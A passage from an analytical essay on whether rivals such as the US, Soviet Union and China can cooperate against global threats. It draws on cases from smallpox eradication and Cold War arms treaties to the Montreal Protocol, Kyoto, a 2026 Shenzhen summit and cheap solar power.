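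Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reported that they asked for up to another year. When they met again in November, Algeria, speaking for African countries, pressed for a system that would let countries or regions keep control of samples and data. To gain access, manufacturers would have to accept the country's or region's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). The round ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Three more rounds are due between January and March, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article hostile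 to the agreement.

The deadlock is mainly about who gets what and how to enforce it. National loyalty makes it worse because it gives poorer countries reason to doubt promises made before a crisis. In 2021 they saw governments hoard scarce vaccine. Tighter national control over samples would give these countries more bargaining power, but it could also slow the response to an outbreak and harm their own people.

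The United States is not part of these talks. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In the order, he criticised WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its susceptibility to political influence, and complained that China paid much less than the United States did. His administration later rejected changes to the International Health Regulations, partly on grounds of national sovereignty. The American absence makes the exchange less valuable to countries with samples, because many leading vaccine makers are American, but it did not cause the dispute over contracts.

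### Lieven's case for national loyalty

The writer Anatol Lieven reached the opposite conclusion about nationalism in *Climate Change and the Nation State* (2020). Lieven argued that cutting emissions requires sacrifices for people not yet born, which few will make for humanity in general. A nation is different because its members see it as a community linking their ancestors to their descendants. People have long paid taxes and fought wars for their nations, and only states can change whole economies. Lieven therefore wanted leaders to present climate change as a threat to the nation's survival. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto had also recognised that "mankind" feels abstract, but its signatories hoped people would learn to care about it, while Lieven wanted to use the national loyalty people already had.

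In five of the six countries that Grimalda and colleagues studied, people identified more with their nation than with their local community or the world. New Zealanders accepted closed borders and strict lockdowns to protect one another. In *Local Reasons to Give Globally*, a study of South Koreans and Americans, Buchan, Jeong and Ward (2017) found that some people who identified strongly with a local group extended that loyalty to the world.

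But people who feel attached to their nation do not necessarily give more money to it. In Grimalda and colleagues' experiments, people with a stronger national identity did not give significantly more even to an account that benefited their own country. However, only a few dollars were at stake, and the game did not present the country as in danger, which is how Lieven would want leaders to present it.

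National loyalty is not the only thing that can motivate sacrifice for later generations. In an experiment published in 2014, Oliver Hauser and colleagues let groups of five take units from a shared pool. If a group took more than half of it, later groups got nothing. Most players limited what they took for the sake of people they would never meet, without any appeal to the nation. A selfish minority still used up the pool in most cases, but the pool survived when players voted on how much everyone could take. This supports Lieven's view that people need an authority able to bind the minority, which at present usually means a state.

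Even strong loyalty to future citizens may not be enough to make a country cut emissions alone. In the earlier example of ten countries, cutting emissions costs a country 4.5 and brings it a benefit of 1. Suppose that benefit covers only people alive today, and counting future citizens raises it to 3. The country would still lose 1.5 by cutting alone. If the benefit rose to 5, it would gain 0.5, and all ten countries would cut without a treaty. Lieven's approach therefore works best in large countries that expect severe damage, because they would keep more of the benefit of their own cuts.

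Keeping vaccine doses at home deprives other countries of them, whereas cutting emissions for patriotic reasons also helps foreigners, so the vaccine record does not refute Lieven. It does suggest that national loyalty would be a poor basis for climate aid, because money spent abroad cannot be spent at home. In a country that depends on oil exports, concern for later generations might even be a reason to protect the industry that pays for their schools and hospitals.

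## Whether rivals can cooperate while they remain rivals

The necessary version of the precondition claim is that rivalry must ease before rivals can reduce a global risk together. A clear case of rivals doing so while their rivalry was intense would refute it. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on four global problems during the Cold War, but their relations were much worse at some of those times than at others.

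### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Assembly to eradicate smallpox and offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. The Soviet Union had left WHO about ten years earlier and returned after Nikita Khrushchev adopted a policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West, so relations had improved slightly before the proposal. But the United States gave the plan little support. *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela 2010) describes the plan as a Soviet attempt to take the lead in international health from the United States, which was backing a campaign against malaria. For several years the smallpox programme had five staff and at most $200,000 a year.

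President Lyndon Johnson committed the United States to smallpox eradication in 1965. By then the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, so Johnson wanted a cheap way to show goodwill. That same year, he sent combat troops to Vietnam and Soviet missiles began shooting down American planes there, so the United States joined while part of its rivalry with the Soviet Union was getting worse. WHO began a much larger campaign in 1967, after winning approval by only two votes, according to Origins' *WHO and the Eradication of Smallpox*.

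The Soviet Union gave 1.4 billion doses of smallpox vaccine between 1958 and 1979. The United States spent $32 million and provided more than 100 technical staff, and 40 other countries contributed $28 million, according to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*. Both superpowers gained directly from eradication. The United States had been spending $15–20 million a year to control smallpox at home, so eradication would repay its contribution in about two years. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease within its borders by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Neither could safely stop vaccinating until every other country was free of smallpox.

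Officials on both sides kept their disagreements quiet. The Soviet government had wanted one of its own scientists to run the programme, but came to trust the American who got the job, Donald Henderson. When some Soviet vaccine proved ineffective, Henderson worked with Soviet officials to fix the problem without embarrassing them in public. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the analysis of samples. WHO also let the superpowers share the credit, which neither would have wanted the other to have alone.

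Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in 1967. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

### The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. They agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but could continue underground.

In this case a thaw came first. The Cuban Missile Crisis had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in October 1962. The following June, President John F. Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech on relations with the Soviet Union, and the two governments agreed to set up their direct line. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in July, and negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks.

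The United States and Britain had proposed a similar treaty in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. This suggests that the thaw mattered, but other things had changed too. The Soviet Union had completed a long series of large tests, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which was trying to build a bomb and would be isolated by a ban. The thaw also grew out of the most dangerous moment of the Cold War, so this case is weak evidence that governments must wait for calmer times.

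The treaty's design also helped. Earlier talks on a complete ban had stalled because underground explosions can look like earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to tell them apart, while the Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered no more than three. A partial ban avoided what Coe and Vaynman call the trade-off between transparency and security, because each side could detect atmospheric explosions from outside the other's territory.

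The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere again after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The two superpowers alone had carried out more than 400 such tests. France and China did not sign, and continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after 1963.

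### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States had nearly half a million troops in Vietnam and the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam. Both made concessions in Europe. The United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that would have given West Germany a share of control. The Soviet Union stopped objecting to American nuclear weapons in West Germany, as long as they stayed under American control.

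Countries began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968. Seven weeks later, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. President Johnson called off planned talks on limiting missiles, and the US Senate did not approve the treaty until March 1969. The treaty survived the delay because neither superpower wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire them and allow the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament. The superpowers also tried to stop countries outside the treaty from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test,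 and pressure from several governments apparently prevented the test.

In 1963 Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since some countries would have gone without the weapons anyway because of the cost or because an ally protected them. Most of the restraint fell on countries other than the two superpowers, whose combined stockpile grew from roughly 39,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in 1986.

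### The Montreal Protocol

By 1987 US-Soviet relations were improving quickly. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September, three months before Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty. The protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it required developed countries to halve their use by 1998, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

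The United States was the largest producer of CFCs and pushed for strong limits. The Soviet Union was more reluctant, and obtained a clause that let it finish factories already in its five-year plan. American officials had good reason to lead because the United States, like Olson's largest member, would gain even if it acted alone. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that unilateral cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion, mostly from preventing cancer.

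Three features kept the agreement together:

- Members stopped trading in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out lost both suppliers and customers.
- Companies developed affordable substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and a ban then helped it to sell their replacements.
- Richer members paid developing countries for the extra cost of switching.

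Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040. Russia missed its 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, mainly because its economy was collapsing and not because it was hostile to the West. It stopped production in 2000 with foreign money.

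The Montreal Protocol followed a thaw in relations, so it is weak evidence about intense rivals. The test ban also followed a thaw, though a brief one. Smallpox eradication and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are better evidence against the claim that rivalry must ease before rivals can cooperate, because much of the work on them took place during the Vietnam War.

### Sears on threats to humanity

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears looked for a pattern across a wider set of cases, asking why states so often fail to treat threats to humanity as emergencies. His work was a dissertation that, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022.

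Sears started from securitisation theory, which holds that a danger becomes a matter of security when someone with authority describes it as a threat to survival and the intended audience agrees. A government can then take measures that people would not normally accept. The number of deaths does not determine which dangers are treated as security matters. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies Sears's ideas to AI, gives the example of a power station whose pollution kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Bombing it would seem insane, but bombing a missile site that had killed five people might not.

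Sears argued that two descriptions of a global threat compete: that humanity is in danger and states must restrain themselves, and that the nation is in danger from a rival and must become stronger. States act to protect humanity when the great powers agree on the first description, and fail to when rivalry makes the second more convincing. Which description prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence, and what leaders believe about the threat.

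*Against Aschenbrenner* lists the ten cases that Sears examined and four that count as at least partial successes.

| At least partial success | Failure |
|---|---|
| The spread of nuclear weapons | International control of atomic energy |
| Biological weapons | Prohibition of nuclear weapons |
| The ozone hole | Global warming |
| Nuclear winter | The climate emergency |
| | Biodiversity loss |
| | Artificial intelligence |

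The ten cases are not independent tests, since four concern nuclear weapons and two of the failures concern climate change. Whether each case was a success or a failure is also open to dispute. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute written after Sears's death, Haydn Belfield (2023) questioned whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union cheated so extensively. Nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet, is another doubtful success. American scientists drew wide attention to it in 1983, and Gorbachev later said it had influenced him, but the superpowers' arsenals kept growing for three more years.

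Sears counted a case as a failure if the response was not "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". Reducing a danger is much easier than neutralising it. For instance, countries' climate pledges would slightly reduce projected warming, so a lenient reader could count them as a partial success.

Consensus is also hard to separate from success. If the best evidence that great powers agreed about a threat is that they acted on it, it is not surprising that consensus and action go together. A stronger test would measure what leaders believed before they negotiated. Sears's detailed studies of atomic energy in the 1940s, biological weapons around 1970 and AI since 2014 could help, but three cases are too few to establish how often the pattern holds.

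Even if Sears is right, rivals may agree about one threat while competing over everything else, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Biological Weapons Convention dates from 1972, when relations had improved, and the ozone treaty from 1987. Belfield suggested counting the control of anti-ballistic missiles as another success, and that treaty also dates from 1972. The record is consistent with lower rivalry making consensus more likely, but it does not show that rivalry has to fall before the great powers can agree on anything.

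### Other explanations for failure

Sears's theory centres on great-power rivalry, but other researchers have proposed causes that would remain even if relations improved. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) blames the system of sovereign states itself. It argues that states assume they will exist indefinitely, so officials tend to treat nuclear weapons and climate change as problems that humanity can live with forever. The article finds this tendency in the 1940s talks on atomic energy and in climate talks between 1987 and 1992. The ozone treaty is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the same kinds of states acted on a long-term danger in 1987.

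*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but gives more weight to timing. When scientists invented the atomic bomb, leaders disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up.

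Each generation may also be tempted to keep nuclear weapons. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* explains that people alive today get most of the benefit if nuclear deterrence prevents major wars, while future generations bear much of the risk that it will fail. If that risk were 1 per cent a year, a president would face a risk of about 4 per cent during a four-year term and could decide that this was not the time to change course. If every president decided the same, the risk over a century would be 63 per cent.

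The summary suggests that AI could follow the same path if each more powerful system brings large profits and only a small added risk. Rivalry would make this worse, but companies that discount the future could behave this way even without rivals. The argument depends more on rivalry in the case of nuclear weapons, since states that did not fear attack would have little use for a deterrent.

In an earlier article, Sears proposed making humanity's survival the goal of security policy. Hobson and Corry (2023) replied in *Existential security* that someone has to decide what threatens humanity and what must be done about it, and that powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's. Chinese suspicions that AI safety is an excuse for containment show how this could get in the way of an agreement, because appeals to humanity's survival will not produce a consensus if a rival takes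 "humanity" to mean American interests.

*Against Aschenbrenner* counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on superintelligence, and argues that such writing helps create the race it describes. The counts show what Aschenbrenner emphasised, but not whether he changed anyone's policy.

### Were these the easy cases?

Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to make rivals cooperate (*America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, 2026). He cites ozone, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as precedents, and adds that governments have recently agreed to UN treaties on cybercrime and the oceans.

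Such a list can mislead because rivals are most likely to succeed where their interests clash least. Suppose rivals face 20 global problems, five of which they could solve with little sacrifice. If they solve four of those five and none of the rest, a list of successes will show that they can cooperate, but not whether they can solve the 15 harder problems. The table compares the four Cold War cases with two harder problems.

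| Problem | What each rival would give up | Could each check on the other? | Would cheating give a military advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Money, vaccine and staff | Mostly, because the disease was easy to recognise | No |
| Atmospheric tests | One way of testing weapons | Yes, from outside | A small one |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | The option of sharing them with allies | Partly | Possibly, through a newly armed ally |
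| Damage to the ozone layer | Chemicals with affordable substitutes | Mostly, through production and trade figures | No |
| Climate change | Fuels that supply about four-fifths of the world's energy | Mostly, through energy data and satellites | Little |
| A joint slowdown in AI | A possible economic and military lead | Poorly, without access to laboratories | Possibly a very large one |

The Montreal Protocol is the closest match for climate change. Phasing out CFCs and cutting greenhouse gas emissions both require action by many countries, and both threaten particular industries. But the interests threatened by climate policy are much larger. A few companies made CFCs and could profit from their replacements, while whole governments depend on selling oil. Cheaper solar power and batteries make the two problems more alike, but they do not replace the oil revenue that Saudi Arabia would lose.

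AI poses several problems, some of which resemble the Cold War successes. Keeping powerful models away from terrorists resembles non-proliferation, because the leading countries would mainly be restricting others. Sharing a method for making AI systems safer resembles sharing a vaccine, provided the method does not also make the systems more capable. An agreement by the United States and China to limit their own most advanced AI does not closely resemble any of the four cases. It is more like the Baruch Plan, which failed.

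The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles is the best counterexample. It stopped both superpowers from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles, which each might have wanted. But satellites could detect the large radars that such defences need, and the two governments signed the treaty when relations were unusually good. It supports the view that rivals can restrain themselves in important ways, but doesn't show whether they could have done so in a tense year such as 1962 or 1983.

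A defender of the necessary version could accept all this and limit the claim to hard problems. Rhys Lewis-Jones comes close to that position in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (2025), arguing that humanity's security probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons, which would involve restoring great-power relations and replacing deterrence with security arrangements that include former adversaries. The claim is plausible for abolition, because a state that expects to fight its rival has an obvious reason to keep its weapons. But Lewis-Jones also thinks that states will change course only if they see it as in their national interest. If they can see that before relations improve, the shared interest could come first and better relations could follow.

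### When one quarrel spreads to other issues

Even where rivals share an interest, a dispute about something else can interrupt their cooperation. When John Kerry asked China in September 2021 to keep climate apart from other disagreements, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said climate cooperation was like an oasis, which will sooner or later become desert if the land around it is desert. The desert stood for the rest of the relationship, which included American sanctions and support for Taiwan.

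China acted on Wang's comparison less than a year later. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022, and three days later China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of talks and cooperation with the United States. The table shows when five of them restarted.

| Channel | When it restarted |
|---|---|
| Climate talks | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them in November 2022, and Kerry returned to Beijing in July 2023. |
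| Talks on defence policy | January 2024 |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | January 2024 |
| Talks on safety at sea and in the air | April 2024 |
| Calls between regional military commanders | September 2024 |

The US and Chinese militaries began talks in 1998 to prevent collisions at sea and in the air. The talks stopped for 20 months. Since the talks resumed, the two militaries have met twice a year, and they have agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

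While the safety talks were suspended, several encounters came close to disaster. In June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across an American destroyer's path in the Taiwan Strait at a distance of about 150 yards. That October a Chinese fighter flew within 10 feet of an American bomber at night. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky interceptions of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. However, the count begins almost a year before Pelosi's visit, so the suspension did not cause the whole increase. The Pentagon also reported fewer dangerous encounters from late 2023, before the talks restarted, so an order from Beijing probably mattered more than the meetings did. But the suspension did remove a routine way to discuss each incident before the next one.

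The harm to the climate is harder to find. The two governments had agreed in Glasgow in November 2021 to set up a working group on cutting emissions, and the suspension delayed it. But China continued its climate policy, installing 87 gigawatts of solar power in 2022 and more than 200 in 2023. This fits Aklin and Mildenberger's finding that governments mostly set climate policy for domestic reasons, and it suggests that a year without bilateral talks changed emissions very little.

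China could have had reason to suspend climate talks from which it also benefited. Suppose the talks are worth 2 to China and 4 to the United States, and China would count another visit like Pelosi's as a loss of 10. If suspending the talks has a 30 per cent chance of preventing such a visit, China gives up 2 for an expected gain of 3. The threat works only if the United States values the talks, so when American officials called climate change a danger to humanity, they also made the talks a better bargaining tool for China.

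Chinese pressure may have had some effect, though the evidence is weak. Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of going to Taipei. But the large military exercises China held around Taiwan after Pelosi's visit were probably a stronger warning than the loss of climate talks. China used linkage again in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks in response to American weapons sales to Taiwan. Those talks had begun only eight months earlier.

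Cooperation through larger international bodies held up better. In December 2022, while most of the channels were still closed, China presided over a UN summit in Montreal at which nearly 200 governments agreed on targets for protecting nature. The smallpox campaign had also run through an international organisation, which let Soviet and American doctors work together without their governments having to announce a partnership. A hotline or a meeting about near-collisions is harder to protect in this way, because it requires the two rivals to speak to each other directly.

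## Whether better relations are enough, and whether rivalry can help

If lower rivalry were sufficient for cooperation, the great powers should have dealt with many shared threats between 1991 and 2001. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia was seeking Western loans, and China's economy was less than a seventh the size of America's. The great powers still quarreled, over Taiwan and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia among other things, but they had less reason to fear one another than at any time since 1945.

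The table lists six measures from those years and what the United States decided about each. The Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds majority.

| Measure | Decision in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nunn–Lugar programme to secure Soviet weapons | The Senate approved it 86–8 in November 1991. | It ran for two decades. |
| START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons | The Senate approved it 93–6 in October 1992. | Both sides met the limits by December 2001. |
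| Chemical Weapons Convention | The Senate approved it 74–26 in April 1997. | Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | The Senate opposed its main terms in advance, 95–0, in July 1997. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. | The United States never ratified it. |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | The Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. | It has not come into force. |
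| Inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention | The Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. | The talks collapsed. |

### What worked after the Cold War

START I limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 nuclear warheads under the treaty's counting rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*, American inspectors made 335 visits in the treaty's first seven years and Russian inspectors made 243. Fear of exposing secrets had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, and a state that no longer expects an attack has less to lose by showing where its missiles are. But the two governments negotiated for almost ten years before signing the treaty in July 1991, so they did much of the work while they were still rivals. START II, signed in January 1993, never came into force.

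The Nunn–Lugar programme began with up to $400 million from the American defence budget. The money was used to dismantle missiles and guard nuclear material in the former Soviet Union, and to help Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine give up the nuclear weapons they had inherited. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of Kazakhstan. Like the largest member of a group in Olson's theory, the United States had reason to pay alone, because a stolen Soviet bomb might have ended up in an American city. Russia received money for work it could not easily afford.

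The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into civilian chemical plants as well as military sites. American chemical companies supported it, partly because it restricts trade with countries that don't join. Even so, Congress barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country and let the president refuse some inspections on security grounds.

### What blocked the rest

Five months before governments met in Kyoto, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) said that a climate treaty must limit developing countries' emissions in the same period as those of rich countries, and must not seriously harm the American economy. Fifty-four Republicans and 41 Democrats voted for the resolution. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which in the Senate's view met neither condition, but never asked the Senate to approve it. George W. Bush repeated both objections to four senators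 in the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), and added that coal generated more than half of America's electricity.

Military rivalry had little to do with this. The resolution named China, but it also named Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea, an American ally. The senators objected to free riding and wanted to protect industries at home, so both accounts of climate politics fit. They were also right that emissions in developing countries would grow quickly. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006.

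America's former rivals wanted the test ban. Russia and China condemned the Senate's rejection of the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, which fell 19 votes short. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that American warheads might become unreliable without testing. Suspicion of Russia played some part, since the CIA could not rule out small secret explosions at a Russian test site.

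Party politics mattered too. In a case of issue linkage within a single government, Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, refused to hold hearings on the test ban treaty until Clinton submitted the Kyoto Protocol and changes to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* recounts that by mid-September 1999 opponents of the test ban had lined up 34 senators, enough to block it. The Republican leadership then offered a quick vote, with debate limited to 18 hours. Sixty-two senators said they would rather wait, but a few determined opponents prevented a delay. The association campaigned for the treaty and may overstate the importance of these tactics. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, said that senators had voted against a treaty they thought nobody could verify.

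The biological weapons protocol is a more doubtful example of failure without rivalry. Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the draft. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said inspectors would have almost no chance of finding a hidden programme in other countries but might expose American biodefence work and company secrets. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, replied that Clinton would have accepted the protocol.

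Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argued that the talks on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have failed even with American support. Western governments suspected Russia of continuing the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russia wanted the protocol to treat stocks of germs below a certain size as legitimate, and opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Iran, China and others wanted to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment, and every country had a veto. If Ward was right, distrust left over from the Cold War would have blocked the protocol whatever the United States did.

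Kyoto is therefore the clearest case against the claim that better relations are enough to produce cooperation. The weapons agreements fit the weaker claim that lower rivalry makes cooperation more likely, although six measures from one decade cannot prove it. Low rivalry may also have removed a reason to cooperate, because a country without a strong rival has less to gain from a treaty that limits everyone's weapons. Clinton accused the test ban's opponents of believing that the United States could "go it alone" at the height of its power.

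### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for about 80 minutes. It was the first three-way meeting between the leaders of their countries. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* gives the four points of their joint statement:

- A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the three countries will hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.
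- They will promote reform of the United Nations.
- They plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products.
- The International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction, and should respect state consent and the immunity of officials.

The declaration set no limits on nuclear weapons and no date for the talks. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* noted that it also gave no target for fuel supplies. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

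Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the leaders of five nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball, the association's director, pointed out in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the 2022 statement went further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The same five countries have held talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without producing any arms control.

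The fuel pledge responded to a real shortage. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had been disrupted since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, an opinion article that defends the summit, notes that diesel prices reached a record in September. In October Asia was still importing 10 per cent less refined fuel than before the war. If the three countries only replace the lost supplies, emissions would return to roughly what they would have been without the disruption. If they produce more than that, fuel will be cheaper and people will burn more of it. The three emit about half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, yet none of their four points concerned climate change, and COP31 collapsed three days later.

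Great powers can therefore agree on terms that fail to reduce a shared danger, or that make it worse. The three governments settled on what suited them all, including less interference from the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest and is under sanctions from the Trump administration. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, summed it up: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer."

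But Shenzhen is a poor test of what would happen if the rivalry eased, because leaders can meet cordially while their countries remain rivals. That morning Trump had complained on Fox News about how fast China was building nuclear weapons. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. Trump said that when he asked China to stop, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may or may not mean that China's position is softening.

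It is also too early to judge the promised talks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three countries could start with an agreement to warn one another before launching missiles. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, but those two have none with each other. According to the Russian news agency Bashinform, the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said a week after the summit that nobody had yet scheduled separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks, although the foreign ministries could arrange further steps themselves. START I took almost a decade to negotiate, so the lack of a date after one week is little evidence of whether the talks will succeed.

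### How solar panels and batteries became cheap

Competition between countries has done more for the climate than the Shenzhen declaration is likely to. American engineers built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. From 2000, Germany guaranteed anyone who installed panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese companies expanded to meet the demand, using machines bought from German, Swiss and American suppliers. Chinese local governments competed to attract factories with cheap land and loans. When European subsidies shrank, the national government created a huge market at home.

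Solar panel prices fell as factories grew and engineers learned to waste less material. The price has dropped by roughly 20 per cent each time the world's total production has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut it by 89 per cent. Battery prices fell in a similar way, first for laptops and phones and then for cars.

| | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panel, per watt of capacity | About $2 | About $0.10 |
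| Lithium-ion battery pack, per kilowatt-hour | More than $1,000 | $108 |
| Solar capacity added worldwide | About 17 gigawatts | More than 500 gigawatts |
| Electric cars sold worldwide | Fewer than 20,000 | More than 20 million |

The 2025 battery price is an average from the research company BloombergNEF. China made more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels and installed about 315 gigawatts of solar capacity itself that year.

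Cheap equipment can remove the incentive to free ride. In the example of ten countries, no country would cut alone at the original cost of 4.5. If the cost falls to 0.8, below the benefit of 1 that a country gets from its own cut, every country gains by cutting whatever the others do. All ten then cut without a treaty, for a total gain of 92. But a smaller fall in cost may not help. At a cost of 1.5, only two countries would cut, and the ten would gain less in total than from the treaty of five at the original cost. Technology solves the problem only once countries have selfish reasons to buy clean energy, and oil exporters cannot veto those purchases at a summit. Solar power already meets this condition in many sunny countries, but most clean steel and cement does not yet.

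Rivalry between countries seems to deserve only part of the credit for this. Much of the competition was between Chinese companies, which cut prices so far that the largest panel makers lost billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025. The Chinese government also wanted cleaner air and less imported oil, but it also treated these industries as a national contest, naming new energy and electric vehicles among seven "strategic emerging industries" in 2010. The United States responded in 2022 with subsidies for its own factories. By then panels were already cheap, and the earlier gains had depended on open trade, with German customers, foreign machines and American investors.

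### Tariffs and the American retreat

Rivalry has since made some of that trade more expensive. The United States has taxed Chinese solar cells since 2012, and in 2024 it raised one of its tariffs on them to 50 per cent and its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 per cent. American buyers paid more than twice the world price for panels in 2025. John Helveston and colleagues estimated in 2022 that using global supply chains, rather than relying increasingly on domestic factories, had saved the United States $24 billion on panels between 2008 and 2020. They expected panels to cost 20 to 25 per cent more in 2030 if large countries turned to their own manufacturers.

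Governments have a reason to pay somewhat more for solar panels and batteries made outside a rival country. A country that buys nearly all of them from a rival gives that rival a means of pressure, and in 2025 China restricted exports of the technology for making some battery materials. A second supplier would also protect other buyers if one country's factories stopped. In the meantime, however, higher prices slow the replacement of coal, oil and gas.

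A country that is losing the clean energy race can also leave it. In July 2025 Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power, and the Trump administration has promoted American oil and gas instead. Winning the race does not guarantee lower emissions either. China leads the world in solar power, but in 2024 it began building more coal-fired capacity than all other countries combined.

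### When competition helps

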